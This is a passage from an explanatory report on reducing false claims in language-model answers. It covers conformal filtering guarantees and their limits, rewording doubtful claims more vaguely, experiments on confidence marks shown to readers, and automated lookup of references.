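With nine labelled answers and a target of 80%, step 4 picks the eighth threshold. If the nine thresholds are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the program keeps claims that score at least 0.8.

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all the thresholds are ranked. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth labelled threshold is therefore 8/10, and when that happens, every remaining claim is true. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled answers, because with only nine, the rule would use a tenth labelled threshold, which doesn't exist.

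The filter guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the whole filtered answer contains no false claims. This holds even if the scores are poor, but the filter then has to remove nearly everything, and an empty answer counts as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 requests from each of three data sets. About a quarter of the biographies had no false claims. Filtering out doubtful claims raised this share to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

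### Hard topics and changed conditions

The guarantee holds on average across requests. If easy and hard topics are equally common, a filter could meet a 90% target with 99% clean answers on the easy topics and 81% on the hard ones. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) criticise single thresholds for this reason in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*.

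Two studies found this problem in practice. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the single-threshold method to biographies with a target of 80%. The method produced clean answers for 85% of people whose Wikipedia pages had many views, but for only 74% of those whose pages had few. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) also found that the method's reliability varied with page views.

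One remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each group of requests. In Noh and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of clean answers from 73% to 80% on the medical questions most likely to produce false claims. The guarantee then holds for each group, provided the developer has defined the group in advance and has enough labelled answers for it. Unless the developer makes strong assumptions about the data, a filter with a separate guarantee for every possible request would have to return almost nothing.

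The guarantee can also fail when the labelled answers differ from the ones the filter later receives. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds with claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from the small model Qwen3 4B. The share of clean answers fell below the target with several scoring methods, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data restored the target level, but left many more answers empty. A developer would therefore need new labels after changing the model, or when users start asking about new subjects.

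### How much the filters remove

A guarantee for the whole answer is much stricter than a rule for single items. Noh and colleagues show that, with perfect scores and independent errors, the best filter adds claims from most to least probable while the product of their probabilities stays above the target. It then decides at random whether to add the next claim, so that it hits the target exactly. For the ten references above and a target of 80%, the three most probable references have a product of 0.86, and a fourth lowers it to 0.77. The filter would therefore usually keep three references, while the item rule keeps five.

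Real scores are worse than this, so filters remove more claims in practice. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on two small models that could search for documents up to three times before answering. The table compares the share of all claims that the filters kept in four studies.

| Study | Answers | Target | Claims kept |
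|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies | 80% | About half |
| Cherian and colleagues | Medical answers | 90% | 24%, or 39% with a learned mix of four scores |
| Noh and colleagues | Medical answers | 90% | 2% with a single threshold, 50% with their method |
| Noh and colleagues | Biographies | 90% | 1% with a single threshold, 25% with their method |
| Rehman and Yeh | Answers based on retrieved documents | 90% | 20–60% |
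| Rehman and Yeh | Answers based on retrieved documents | 95% | 4–31% |

The two medical studies took their questions from the same collection, but the simplest filter kept 24% of the claims in one and 2% in the other, so the details of the scoring evidently matter a great deal. Noh and colleagues' method combines ratings from three language models, and better scores explain part of its advantage.

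In Rehman and Yeh's study, most of the removed claims were probably true, since 56% to 76% of the answers had no unsupported claim before filtering. They set each cutoff using only 30 labelled answers. For a 95% target, the rule picks the 30th of 30 thresholds, so the worst answer alone determines the cutoff.

Empty answers also made the filter look more reliable than it was, because they counted as meeting the standard. With GPT-4o-mini on the Google questions, 96.4% of filtered answers met the standard, but only 9.7% had any content. Of the answers with content, 71.7% were fully supported on average across the repeated tests. Pooling the tests lowers this to about 63%.

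Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to keep more of an answer's claims. The first is to tolerate a few errors. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, and suggest such a rule for requests where errors do little harm, such as ten ideas for a holiday. The second is to lower the guarantee when meeting it would mean deleting too much. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it. Across their medical questions, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims with guarantees between 50% and 85%.

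### Vaguer statements and shorter lists

Deleting a doubtful claim also deletes whatever the model did know about it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace doubtful claims with vaguer statements. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions, and a program picks the most specific one whose confidence reaches the threshold. The model then combines the selected statements into a new answer. In their example, a 2023 advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The vaguer statement "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true.

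To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They used

I = 1 − ln(number of entities that fit the claim) / ln(number of entities of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" 0.28. Goren and colleagues plotted the share of false claims against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve. For all five models and both sets of requests, the area was 10% to 36% smaller with rewording than with deletion, so rewording left fewer errors for the same amount of information.

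Fewer errors did not always make the answers more useful. In 100 blind comparisons with the original answers, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the reworded version 58 times and the original 21 times. But for GPT-5.2's answers, it chose the original 12 times and the reworded version three times, often because both were about equally correct and the original had more detail. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the five models. High thresholds can also remove almost everything from an answer. A forecast about social media in 2035 shrank to the statement that users will meet online and interact with software.

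Goren and colleagues did not test references. Vaguer wording is less useful there, since a court cannot look up "a Wisconsin case on this point". But it could help with the most common error in references to real papers, which is invented co-authors. A model with high confidence in the title and first author could give those and leave out the other names.

The model could also stop before it reaches the requested number of items, which avoids generating items only to delete them. This suits lists that begin with the model's most reliable knowledge, as Qwen2.5-32B's reference lists did, and a probe could trigger the stop. But a good item may follow a bad one. The newspaper's summer reading list had its invented books first, so stopping early would have kept only fakes. Mohri and Hashimoto included a score based only on a claim's position as a baseline, which amounts to cutting off the end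 of the answer. For practical use, they suggest scores based on agreement or stated confidence.

Another drawback of deleting items or stopping early is that the shortened answer can look complete. When Mohri and Hashimoto asked about "John Estes", GPT-4 listed a blues musician, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. The filtered answer described only the musician, so a reader could not tell that the name might belong to anyone else. A note such as "five of the ten references left out because the model was unsure of them" would avoid this false impression and show the reader that the search is unfinished.

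### How readers respond to marks

Marking an item keeps it available and leaves the decision to the reader. Suppose checking an item always gives the right result but takes effort that reduces the item's value to the reader by k. A marked item is then worth pb − k. Marking is better than deleting if p is above k/b, and better than leaving the item unmarked if p is below 1 − k/c. With b at 1, c at 4 and k at 0.3, the program should mark items that score between 0.3 and 0.925. In the ten-item list, it would leave three references unmarked, mark four and delete three, for a total value of 3.8 instead of 3.0.

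The gain from marking doubtful items depends on readers checking them, and the best available experiment did not find that marking led to more checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, the second saw a confidence bar for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

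| Confidence shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the formats improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI about six points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Percentages for each step made people check less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without confidence information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed informative enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources.

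The experiment does not show that accurate marks would fail. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good confidence estimates, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The shading came from token probabilities and the percentages from the model's own statements, so the groups differed in the source of the estimates as well as the size of the marked unit. Participants also had to make one yes-or-no decision about each answer. Looking up the marked entries in a list of references one at a time is easier, but no comparable experiment seems to have tested whether marks help with that task.

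Marking doubtful items also affects how people read the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything that isn't highlighted. This risk is greatest when the marks are based on agreement between the model's repeated answers, because an error that appears in every answer goes unmarked. *SpanUQ* therefore advises against designs that suggest verification, which would rule out a green tick next to a high-scoring reference.

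Marking every entry would not solve this, because if all ten carry the same warning, the reader still doesn't know which to check first. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots already display general warnings. Frequent false alarms, such as those the entity probes produce on mostly accurate lists, would also make the marks less useful.

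### Looking items up instead

For references, checking a catalogue is often better than any of these methods. If each lookup takes only 0.05 off the total value in the example above, the best policy is to check all ten references. This leaves the reader with six real ones on average, for a total value of 5.5. Automated checks make this practical. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a free tool that searches three scholarly databases and returns a result within seconds.

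A reference that a checker can't find may still be real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* checked 9,281 references from 50 survey papers, and its program verified 93.1% of them. Of the 326 that went on to a second check and manual review, only 13 were fabricated, so treating all 326 as fake would have been wrong for 96% of them.

That figure reflects the papers more than the lookup, because hardly any of their references were fake. About 3.5% of the genuine references went to review. Suppose a model listed six real and four invented references. If the lookup failed for the same share of the real ones and for all of the invented ones, about 95% of the "not found" results would be correct. A failed lookup is therefore strong evidence against a reference that a model wrote from memory, but weak evidence against one in a carefully prepared bibliography.

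Lookups can also accept made-up references as real. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined details from different publications, and such a reference can seem genuine if its identifier leads to a real paper. A program therefore has to compare the title and authors as well. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr tried five checking tools and found them useful for early warnings, but the tools misread some references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results.

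For prose, a program can check each claim against a reference text. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did this at least as well as large models asked for a confidence score. They report that the small models used more than 100 times less computation. Their estimates imply a difference of about 30 times for a single pass of gpt-oss-20b, so the larger figure may include repeated scoring.

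Some items have no catalogue or reference text to check against. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for references in two large databases and found that real items most often went unmatched because they were not academic works or because a program had misread their titles. Reports, manuals and web pages often go unmatched for the first reason. New papers may not be indexed yet, and some court decisions never reach a public database. Even when a paper is in a catalogue, someone needs its full text to confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it.

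Other kinds of items are harder to check than references. There may be no public record of what a little-known person studied, what was said at a private meeting or how a company's internal software behaves. A user may also be unable to send a confidential document to a search service. The model's own confidence is then the main evidence available, but it is probably least reliable in these cases, because facts that are hard to look up also tend to be rare in the training data.
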